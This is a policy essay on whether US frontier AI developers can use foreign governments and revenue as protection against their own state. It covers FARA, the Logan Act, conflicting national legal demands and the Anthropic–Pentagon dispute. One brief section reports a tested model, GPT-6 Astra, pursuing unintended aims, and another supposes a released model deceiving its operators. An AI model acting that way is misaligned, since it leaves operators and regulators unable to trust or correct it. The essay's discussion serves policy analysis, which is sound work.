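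Two weeks after that funding round, Trump and Hegseth denounced Anthropic without mentioning its Gulf investors. An official looking for evidence of foreign influence would have found it in the public announcement of the round. Perhaps nobody in the administration cared, or perhaps officials saw that the same complaint would apply to OpenAI and to the president's own Gulf policy. Either way, the administration's approval of other companies' deals seems to have given Anthropic some protection too.

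### What the law forbids

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who do political or public-relations work in the United States at a foreign government's order, request or direction. They must register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do, and those who deliberately fail to do so can face up to five years in prison. The act exempts private, non-political business, so selling Claude to the Australian government or letting AISI test a model would not normally require registration.

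Lobbying is riskier. A developer that urges the White House to restore AISI's access to new models is speaking for itself if it wants the tests for its own reasons, but it may have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act if it is acting because a British minister asked it to. An outsider could not easily tell which was the case. It is less risky for British officials to lobby Washington on a developer's behalf, because that does not make the developer Britain's agent. In February 2025 the Justice Department limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but a later attorney general could reverse that.

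The Logan Act of 1799 sounds more threatening. Unless their own government has authorized it, the act bars Americans from communicating with a foreign government to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. Violators face up to three years in prison. Read literally, the act might cover an executive who discussed with President Macron how Europe could get around the June export controls.

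In more than two centuries, the government has obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act and no convictions. In 1803 a grand jury indicted a Kentucky farmer who had written a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied with France. The second case, in 1852, was closer to an AI developer's situation. Jonas Levy, a merchant with a concession to build a railway across southern Mexico, wrote to Mexico's president opposing a treaty that would have favoured a rival American group. Prosecutors dropped the case when the Mexican president would not hand over the letter. In 1964 a federal judge doubted that the act was constitutional because it was so vague. The act is therefore more useful for making political accusations than for prosecuting people.

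Ownership rules have more practical effect. US law caps foreign shareholdings in airlines but sets no general cap for AI companies. However, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can examine even a minority stake in a company with sensitive technology if the foreign investor gets a board seat or access to technical secrets. That gives developers a reason to offer foreign funds shares without either.

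A company that wants to do classified work must also complete a government form on foreign ownership, control and influence. It must report whether foreigners hold 5 percent or more of its shares, and whether it gets at least 5 percent of its revenue from a single foreign source or at least 30 percent from abroad in total. Answering "yes" doesn't disqualify the company, but officials may demand safeguards before they grant a clearance. The government thus checks for foreign revenue, which would soften the loss of American contracts, before it awards classified contracts.

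### Gestures of loyalty

Anthropic has worked hard to appear patriotic. In August 2025 it created an advisory council of former senators and former defence, intelligence and justice officials. According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, the council was to help the company support the US government "and closely allied democracies". Reuters also said its purpose was to deepen ties with Washington and allied governments. Anthropic thus treated loyalty to the United States and support for its allies as a single goal, which works well as long as those governments agree.

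That month Anthropic also offered Claude to all three branches of the federal government for $1. OpenAI had made federal agencies a similar offer, so Anthropic's was partly ordinary competition for customers. Anthropic pledged $150 million to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, after the Pentagon's designation.

The Pentagon regards Anthropic's Chinese employees as a danger, even though the company restricts Chinese-controlled customers. Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left for Google DeepMind, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China were about 40 percent of his reason for going.

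These gestures didn't prevent the break with the Pentagon. Amodei mentioned the lost Chinese revenue in the statement refusing Hegseth's terms, and the president ordered agencies to drop Claude the next day. The General Services Administration, which had arranged the $1 deal six months earlier, immediately suspended Anthropic's models and announced that it stood with the president. But in June, White House and intelligence officials were promoting a classified contract between Anthropic and the National Security Agency, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. They seem to have valued Claude's capabilities, which would have been just as useful if Anthropic had no advisory council.

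Whether the gestures weaken a hedge depends on the country. Giving up Chinese customers reduced Anthropic's foreign income, but China could never have been a safe source of support for an American developer. Britain, Japan and Australia worry about Beijing too and are unlikely to object to that decision. They might be less comfortable with the company's statement to the Senate that AI companies should put America's national security first. An ally whose hospitals or tax offices rely on Claude would want to know what that means when its interests differ from America's.

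## What does a developer do when two governments demand opposite things?

A company that deals with several governments will sometimes get conflicting demands. It usually obeys the government that can jail its executives, seize its assets or shut down its main business, which for an American AI developer is nearly always the United States. Other governments have won partial concessions, mostly over what a company does in their territory. Cloud and phone companies have had this problem for longer than AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from Microsoft and Apple.

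### How demands collide

The clearest conflict arises when one state requires what another forbids. For example, an American judge may order a company to produce a customer's emails while EU privacy law forbids the company to send them, so it breaks a law whether or not it complies with the order.

Two governments may also each want to be the first to see something, or the only one to see it, as when the White House asked developers to hold new models back from British testers. These conflicts are easier to settle because a developer can serve both governments if one agrees to wait.

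Finally, a state may punish a company for obeying another state. Since 1996, an EU regulation known as the blocking statute has barred European companies from complying with certain American sanctions. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Iran's Bank Melli, and the bank sued under the statute.

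### Foreign law as an excuse

American courts treat a foreign legal duty as one consideration among several. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that American judges could order two French aircraft makers to produce documents, even though French law makes it a crime to supply evidence for foreign lawsuits outside treaty channels. Judges should weigh how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and how much each country's interests would suffer. Many judges also consider how likely the company is to be punished abroad. That risk is low under the French law, because prosecutors have hardly ever used it.

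A company that tries in good faith to obey a court order can face a lighter penalty. In 1958 the US Supreme Court held that a judge should not have thrown out a Swiss company's lawsuit over missing records, because the company had honestly tried to produce them and Swiss secrecy law had stopped it. But in the early 1980s American courts fined the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, a total of $1.825 million at $25,000 a day for holding back records that Cayman Islands law protected.

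A memorandum of understanding would carry very little weight if two governments made conflicting demands. If US officials told Anthropic not to show a model to Australia's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic could comply without breaking Australian law or risking a fine there. If an Australian statute required Anthropic to share the model, a US judge could at least consider the penalty for breaking it.

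### Microsoft and the emails in Ireland

In December 2013 a federal magistrate in New York signed a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that the 1986 law behind the warrant gave American judges no power over data in Ireland. Prosecutors replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so the search would take place there.

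Ireland told the appeals court that it would quickly consider a request under its legal-assistance treaty with the United States. This was a mild intercession, because it gave the judges reason to think prosecutors could get the emails another way. Microsoft won in July 2016, but the judges based their decision on the meaning of the 1986 law, which Congress changed in March 2018, a month after the Supreme Court heard the government's appeal. Prosecutors got a new warrant under the new law, the CLOUD Act, and the court dismissed the case.

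The CLOUD Act requires providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it, but prosecutors seeking the content of messages need a judge's warrant. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, contrasts this with section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' data from American providers without a warrant.

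Microsoft says its lawsuit led Congress to guarantee its right to object to American demands for European data that conflict with EU law. That reading is generous, because the act's special procedure for objecting covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia had one when Microsoft wrote this in April 2025, but the EU did not, so Microsoft would have to rely on the older balancing test for conflicts with EU law. Even under the special procedure, the judge considers how likely and how severe the foreign penalty is, so a memorandum would not help there either.

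### What Microsoft promised Europe

In 2025, Microsoft promised to contest any order to suspend its European cloud services. It announced other commitments the same day, some new and some repeated from earlier years.

| Promise | What it could deliver | Where it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contest a suspension order in court | Delay, and perhaps a victory | Microsoft could lose |
| Put that promise into contracts with European governments and the European Commission | A legal claim if Microsoft gave in without a fight | No claim if Microsoft fought and lost |
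| Appoint a board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres | Directors who answer to European law | The American parent would still own the business and write the software |
| Store back-up code in Switzerland for European partners to use | Continued service for a while after a ban | American updates would stop, and US export rules might still cover the code |
| Challenge demands for customers' data, and compensate customers if it breaks EU law by disclosing the data | Fewer disclosures, and money afterwards | Money can't make the data secret again |
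| Let customers hold their own encryption keys | Data that Microsoft can't read | No protection against losing the service |

The Swiss code would matter most if Microsoft lost in court. Fortune reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would turn to such arrangements if it were losing. How long they would work is disputed. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that systems without updates would take half-years to become seriously risky. But the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, cited an estimate from France's cybersecurity agency that attackers exploit an unpatched flaw within five days on average. Both exchanges are in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026).

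Smith called a suspension order "exceedingly unlikely", according to the Atlantic Council, and he may be right about an order covering all of Europe. The dispute at the International Criminal Court in The Hague involved a single official. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court, but acknowledged that discussions with the court had ended in the disconnection of the court's "sanctioned official".

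Both accounts can be true, since a company can keep serving an institution while an official there loses an account. It is still unclear whether Microsoft or the court made the final decision. Either way, Microsoft's promise would not have helped Khan. It covers orders to suspend cloud operations in Europe, whereas these sanctions made it risky for any American company to serve one named person. In the May 2026 hearing, Google's representative confirmed that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court also under US sanctions, could not open even a private Gmail account.

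In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft's legal director in France, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without France's consent. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he answered, according to the Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. He added that the situation had never arisen. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, Microsoft could refuse only requests that were formally unfounded.

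Eleven months later, at the Assemblée nationale, Chatelain asked the president of Microsoft France, Corine de Bilbao, a similar question about whether Microsoft would have to hand over data once it had lost every appeal. De Bilbao said that the company challenges such demands, that it had never disclosed a French public body's data to a foreign authority, and that there had been one case in three years involving a private company. She did not answer yes or no, and Chatelain took that as a yes. Google's representative said more directly that Google cooperates with judges in every country where it operates.

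Microsoft's record suggests that disclosures are rare, but it doesn't show that Microsoft could refuse a final order. Customers who hold their own encryption keys have better protection, because Microsoft has no readable data to hand over. Limantour didn't know how many customers had chosen to do so.

### Apple and the British order

In January 2025 Britain's Home Office secretly ordered Apple to ensure that it could read the data customers store on iCloud. Apple can't open backups protected by its Advanced Data Protection feature, even when it receives a lawful request, because the feature keeps the keys on customers' own devices, according to The Record. The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act. It covered Apple's users worldwide, and the law barred Apple from revealing it even to the US Congress, according to an *explainer of the issues posed by the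 Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) by FIPR, a British think tank on information policy.

The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain, which let it read British customers' backups again without building a way into everyone else's. It also challenged the order before the tribunal that hears surveillance complaints.

Trump compared the order to something China would do, and his intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, said her lawyers were examining whether it broke Britain's data-sharing agreement with the United States. That agreement gives British police quick access to data held by American companies but forbids them to target Americans. Britain would have lost a lot if the United States had ended the agreement. On 19 August US officials said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, according to the timeline in Computer Weekly's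 *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*.

Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* (2026) reports that the Home Office then issued a new order concerning users in Britain. In August 2026 the tribunal gave notice of a second complaint from Apple, according to Liberty (2026), a British civil rights group that has brought its own case. The US government thus seems to have protected Americans' backups, while Britain kept seeking access to those of its own residents.

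Apple got help from its own government against a foreign one, which is the reverse of using foreign ties as a hedge against its own state. The help worked because the US government had its own reasons to care about the result and had something Britain needed. It also depended on a leak, because if Apple had obeyed the secrecy rule and no newspaper had found out, the US government might not have known there was anything to object to.

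### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

Two days after the announcement about Apple, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The FTC's list of recipients includes Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Ferguson reminded the recipients that section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and warned that obeying foreign governments could be either.

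In the letter, which the FTC published, Ferguson argued that a company may deceive its customers if it promises strong encryption and then weakens it for a foreign government. Failing to prominently disclose the reason may deceive them further. He also argued that weakening Americans' security to placate a foreign power might be unfair even if the company promised nothing. He applied similar reasoning to companies that censor Americans to satisfy foreign rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act.

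A company that weakened Americans' encryption because of a British technical capability notice would break British law by saying so and might break American law by keeping quiet. It could avoid this conflict only by not weakening Americans' encryption.

Ferguson's letter is not a binding rule, and most of his claims are qualified with "may" or "might". A company can also avoid much of the risk by promising less. The law firm Skadden accordingly advised companies in *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) to check that their public statements match their practices. The threat is more serious for companies already under an FTC order, because breaking one can lead to large fines, such as the $5 billion Facebook paid in 2019.

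Ferguson's concern was reasonable. Companies like to run one system everywhere because it's cheaper, so a foreign rule can change what Americans get without any American official approving it. He implied that companies should apply a foreign rule only in the country that made it. Apple could do that with a storage feature. An AI developer could give European users different content filters, but it couldn't easily train a separate frontier model for each country.

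### A regulator asks for a controlled model

Suppose an American developer earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in the EU. The Commerce Department sends the developer a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person its newest model or the technology behind it. The European Commission then uses its powers under the AI Act to demand the results of the developer's safety tests, a description of how it trained the model, and access so that officials can run their own tests.

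The developer would first have to work out which material the export order covers. Test results that don't reveal how to build or run the model might not be covered. The training description probably is, and access to the model certainly is. Inviting the European officials to San Francisco wouldn't help, because of the deemed-export rule.

If the developer refuses, the Commission could fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion, and order the model off the European market. If it supplies the material without a licence, US law allows a civil penalty of roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Deliberate violations can bring a $1 million criminal fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also bar a company from exporting anything.

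| Option | Penalty or cost |
|---|---|
| Obey the US and refuse the Commission | A fine of up to $1.5 billion, and perhaps the loss of EU sales |
| Obey the Commission without a licence | US fines, possible prison for executives, and perhaps the loss of all exports |
| Apply for a US licence and ask the Commission to wait | None if both agree, but the US may refuse and the Commission may fine the developer for the delay |
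| Hand over only the uncontrolled material | A fine if the Commission finds the answer incomplete, and US penalties if the developer has misjudged what is controlled |
| Have the Commission appoint an American expert to test the model in the US | No penalty for the test itself, but the expert's report might need a licence |
| Withdraw the model from the EU | Up to $10 billion a year in lost sales, and possibly a fine for the earlier refusal |
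| Challenge either order in court | Legal costs, and penalties that keep growing unless a judge suspends the order |
| Ask the two governments to settle it | No direct penalty, but no deadline either |

The developer would almost certainly first apply for a licence and hand over whatever it safely could. If the US refused the licence, it would probably disobey the Commission, although the European fine could be much larger than the American one. Its executives live in the United States, and losing the right to export would end its European business anyway. It would also have a financial reason to stay in Europe and fight the fine, because leaving would mean giving up $10 billion every year to avoid paying $1.5 billion once.

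Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent failures. A developer that had sincerely applied for an export licence could argue that its failure was neither. But the Commission would have trouble telling a sincere application from a half-hearted one, so an American export order would give any developer that dislikes sharing a respectable excuse not to.

### Which state usually prevails

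A company that gets opposite orders from two governments usually obeys its host state, mainly because its decision-makers live there. But the location of other staff can matter more than the location of headquarters. Meta is American, but it gave in to China over its purchase of Manus while Manus's founders were unable to leave China. Similarly, American courts could fine the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, because it had an office in Miami.

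The size of a market also matters, but mostly for what a developer does within that market. Europe is important enough to Microsoft that the company wrote promises into its contracts and licensed its software to Bleu, a French cloud service that two French companies run without Microsoft's control. But the three largest American providers hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to the chairman of the French inquiry, so European customers would struggle to leave quickly, which gives Microsoft less reason to go beyond those promises.

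A treaty can spare a company from having to choose which government to obey. Ireland could point to one in the email case, and Britain's agreement with the United States gave Washington a way to press for a narrower order against Apple. No comparable treaty covers a foreign regulator's demand for an export-controlled model.

The more an American frontier developer sells abroad, the more revenue it could lose by obeying Washington, but disobeying remains impractical. Foreign law will probably be most effective where the developer can comply entirely within the foreign country, for example by changing a content filter or storing customers' data locally. The developer can't confine the effects of foreign testing of a new American model to that country.

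## Does hedging serve the public or only the developer?

A hedge makes it easier for a developer to refuse its own government. The public gains if the government is demanding something dangerous and loses if the developer is in the wrong. Foreign support would help the developer in both cases. Most commentators on the Pentagon dispute said little about foreign ties and argued about whether Anthropic should have refused, so applying their views to hedging takes some inference.

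### The case for

Suppose a president wants a developer to help build a file on every American. Much of the work might be legal. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI action plan before leaving government, explained on the podcast EconTalk (2026) that US agencies can buy phone location records and web-browsing data without the law treating this as surveillance. Most people were safe because no agency had enough analysts to go through all the data, and AI removes that limit. A developer that depended entirely on the US government's goodwill would probably help. One with secure income abroad could refuse for longer, and if several developers could do so, no president would control all the most capable systems.

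Several developers have to refuse a government's terms, because it can replace a single supplier. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic. According to Rosen, OpenAI accepted the clause on lawful uses but reportedly negotiated limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI get those limits, but the contract is secret.

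Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* calls Anthropic's restrictions essential while neither the law nor official oversight provides a meaningful check. In *Clawed*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues more broadly that American government increasingly runs on improvised executive action instead of legislation, and he warns against equating government control of AI with democratic control.

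### The case against

The administration objects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was not elected, unlike the president. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that when Pete Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, he wrote that the "ideological whims of Big Tech" would never hold American troops hostage. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, made the practical objection that somebody has to decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive" in the middle of an operation, so a company that writes those words into a contract may end up deciding military questions.

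In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes Luckey but makes a harsher argument. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that important, a company that controls it could one day rival the US military, and the government will either subdue or destroy such a company. This is mainly a prediction about what states do, but it is also a serious warning about hedging, since a developer that enlists foreign governments as protectors is trying to become harder to subdue.

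In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments need private investment so badly that they give companies much of what they want without being asked. A developer that deals with several governments can also tell each one that another is offering easier terms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that power over AI can concentrate in either companies or states, and that individuals lose control over their lives in both cases.

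### How each side answers the other

Ball has the best reply to Hegseth, partly because he concedes that the military probably shouldn't accept a supplier's policy limits. But he points out that defence contracts often restrict how the military can use a product, for example by ruling out certain countries, and that the Trump administration had accepted Anthropic's terms in July 2025. If it changed its mind, it could have cancelled the contract. Ball objected to the punishment, which he called "attempted corporate murder", according to Axios' *Former Trump official*.

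This is a good argument for a company's right to turn down a customer, but a weaker argument for hedging. A developer that only wants to decline a contract needs fair courts and other customers, and it can find both in the United States.

Opponents can reply that Congress's failure doesn't give a chief executive, or a British minister, the authority to take its place. Ball partly agrees. He told EconTalk that if the two prohibitions mattered so much, Anthropic should have refused in 2024 to sell Claude for classified work until Congress had written them into law. Anthropic sold it without waiting for such a law, and for a time Claude was the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems.

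As long as American courts work, the opponents seem to have the better argument about foreign protection. The case for a hedge is strongest if the courts no longer restrain the president, but a developer would then face a state like the one Yukos faced, against which the company's powerful foreign friends achieved very little.

### Misaligned AI

Foreign testers can catch a model that pursues aims its makers didn't intend, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. But their work is just as useful if the developer isn't seeking protection from its own state.

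By giving a developer more support abroad, a hedge could help it resist pressure to allow the use of an unreliable model. That pressure exists. In a January 2026 memorandum that Rosen quotes, the Pentagon said it must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons partly because it thought current models weren't reliable enough to control them.

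But foreign income could also let a developer keep a dangerous model on sale. Suppose the US government discovered that a released model sometimes deceived its operators and ordered the developer to withdraw it. If the government couldn't cut off the developer's foreign income, the developer could keep selling the model abroad while it disputed the evidence. Its foreign customers might well support it, since they would lose the model too, much as foreign leaders asked for access in June without vouching for the models' safety.

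Foreign governments may also regulate more gently if they hope for investment. In February 2025 Britain announced its memorandum with Anthropic on the same day that it changed the "Safety" in AISI's name to "Security". Britain had promised a law on the most powerful models in July 2024, but still had none more than two years later. It had other reasons for the new name and the delay, including a wish to stay on good terms with the Trump administration. AISI doesn't appear to have become more lenient, since it published its findings on Astra. The hope of investment seems more likely to weaken a country's laws than its testers' reports.

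When the risk is a misaligned model, the hedge could help or hurt the public, depending on whether the developer or the government is the better judge of the model. Developers know their models best, but they also lose the most money by withdrawing one.

### Misuse

A hedge does almost nothing to stop criminals or hostile states from misusing a model, though foreign testers do help improve the safeguards that prevent misuse.

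Hedging could make misuse slightly easier by spreading sensitive information. An institute that tests a model learns how to get past its safeguards and perhaps which unknown software flaws the model can find. A developer that cared only about testing would share this information with the few institutes best able to use it and keep it secret, but one that wanted political allies might also include useful governments with weaker security. Anthropic doesn't seem to have done this, since it gave Singapore no priority access to unreleased models.

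Governments can misuse AI too, and a hedge might help a developer refuse to take part in mass surveillance. But it might not help the citizens of the foreign governments that protect the developer. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's ruled out mass surveillance of foreigners, an old worry among US allies. If foreign ties had given those allies much influence over Anthropic, one might expect its agreement to give their citizens some protection.

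The host state's reaction could do more harm than any leak. If US officials restricted a developer's models because they saw the company as partly foreign, security teams would lose tools they use to fix software. Some teams lost such tools to a ban in June, though nothing suggests that foreign ties caused it.

### Concentrated power

Hedging could matter most for the concentration of power, because it takes some control away from the president. That control would pass to the developer's chief executive and a few foreign governments, none of whom answer to American voters.

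People outside the United States might see this differently, since they have no vote there. Ball recalled on EconTalk that while in government he told worried foreign officials to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which he considered much more stable than the US government. He contrasted this with Chinese technology companies, which struggle abroad because everyone regards them as assets of the Chinese military. A developer that can visibly refuse its own government is a safer supplier for everyone else, but the June ban showed that refusing isn't always possible.

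The same foreign customers could give the developer a new kind of power. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, as the D.C. Circuit describes, so a government that runs public services on Claude accepts Anthropic's choices about what the model will and won't do. If dozens of governments did this, the ties that protected Anthropic from Washington would also make those governments dependent on a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

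A hedge might also backfire in the way Thompson expects. A president who thought a developer was slipping out of American control might take it over, which would put more power in one office than if the developer had never hedged. Modest foreign ties held by several competing developers seem much safer than one developer that many governments can't do without.

### Agreements between governments

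Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) criticizes companies and officials for settling the most important limits on AI in contract talks instead of in legislatures or international bodies. AI has no binding treaty like those covering nuclear technology, aviation and research on dangerous germs, and the United States and China have shown little interest in one.

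On a smaller scale, the American and British safety institutes signed a memorandum in April 2024 and later that year jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. Voters can hold governments accountable for such an arrangement, and a company can't easily use it to protect itself. But it didn't stop the White House from asking for models to be held back from AISI in September 2026. A stronger agreement would specify when each institute gets a new model, and on what grounds and for how long one government could delay the other's access.

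*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes much further and proposes that a US-led partnership of allies should eventually carry out most of the largest training runs. According to the paper, the partnership would provide better security than private companies do, but the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, so it recommends oversight by Congress and the courts. Nobody has tried this arrangement. It would end private hedging by removing most of the developers' independence, but they would also lose their ability to refuse a bad order.

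### Published terms and equal access

Publishing the terms of every foreign tie would take little effort. Britain and Australia have already published their memoranda, but the full terms of many other deals remain private. A public register could list what each side gives, including money, early access and any promise of political support, while leaving out test results that would help an attacker. Developers could still work with foreign governments, but would find it harder to secretly trade benefits for their protection. The US government should have to publish its side too, including its August testing framework and any request like the one in September.

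Giving several safety institutes the same access at the same time would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly government or avoid a demanding one. Nine countries and the EU founded a network of such institutes in November 2024, and its members have run joint testing exercises. But they don't have equal access to unreleased models, and Google DeepMind has promised AISI priority. Giving them all equal access would create more places where information could leak, and some of the institutes have few staff. It would be safer to start with three or four that have good security, and to let them test models on computers the developer runs so that no copy leaves the developer's control.

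### Protection in American law

A law that protected developers only when they refused unlawful orders would not have helped Anthropic, because the Pentagon was asking for lawful uses and Anthropic complained that the law allowed too much.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed a broader measure on 4 March 2026. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have stopped agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. A House committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16, according to *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (Nextgov, 2026). In his speech, reproduced in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), he accepted that the Pentagon could ignore a company's advice or choose another supplier. He objected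 only to punishing the company. Ball takes the same position, and it seems right.

The courts have drawn this line less clearly, since they split over Anthropic's two designations. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves other contractors unsure what might count as one. Congress could remove much of that uncertainty by letting agencies cancel contracts freely but requiring evidence of sabotage or foreign control before they blacklist a supplier. Ball also suggests a procurement rule to keep subcontractors from imposing policy limits on the military, which would address one of the Pentagon's main concerns without a blacklist.

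Congress could also restrict the uses themselves. Ball and Thompson disagree about much else, but both think AI surveillance calls for new laws. In March Senator Adam Schiff, another California Democrat, was drafting limits on AI in warfare and surveillance, possibly as part of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July.

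If limits were set by law, the Pentagon couldn't escape them by switching suppliers, for example from Anthropic to OpenAI. Such limits would also reduce the public's need for developers with foreign protectors. But Congress may be slow to pass them. Liccardo reminded his committee that Americans had been waiting 30 years for a simple data privacy law.
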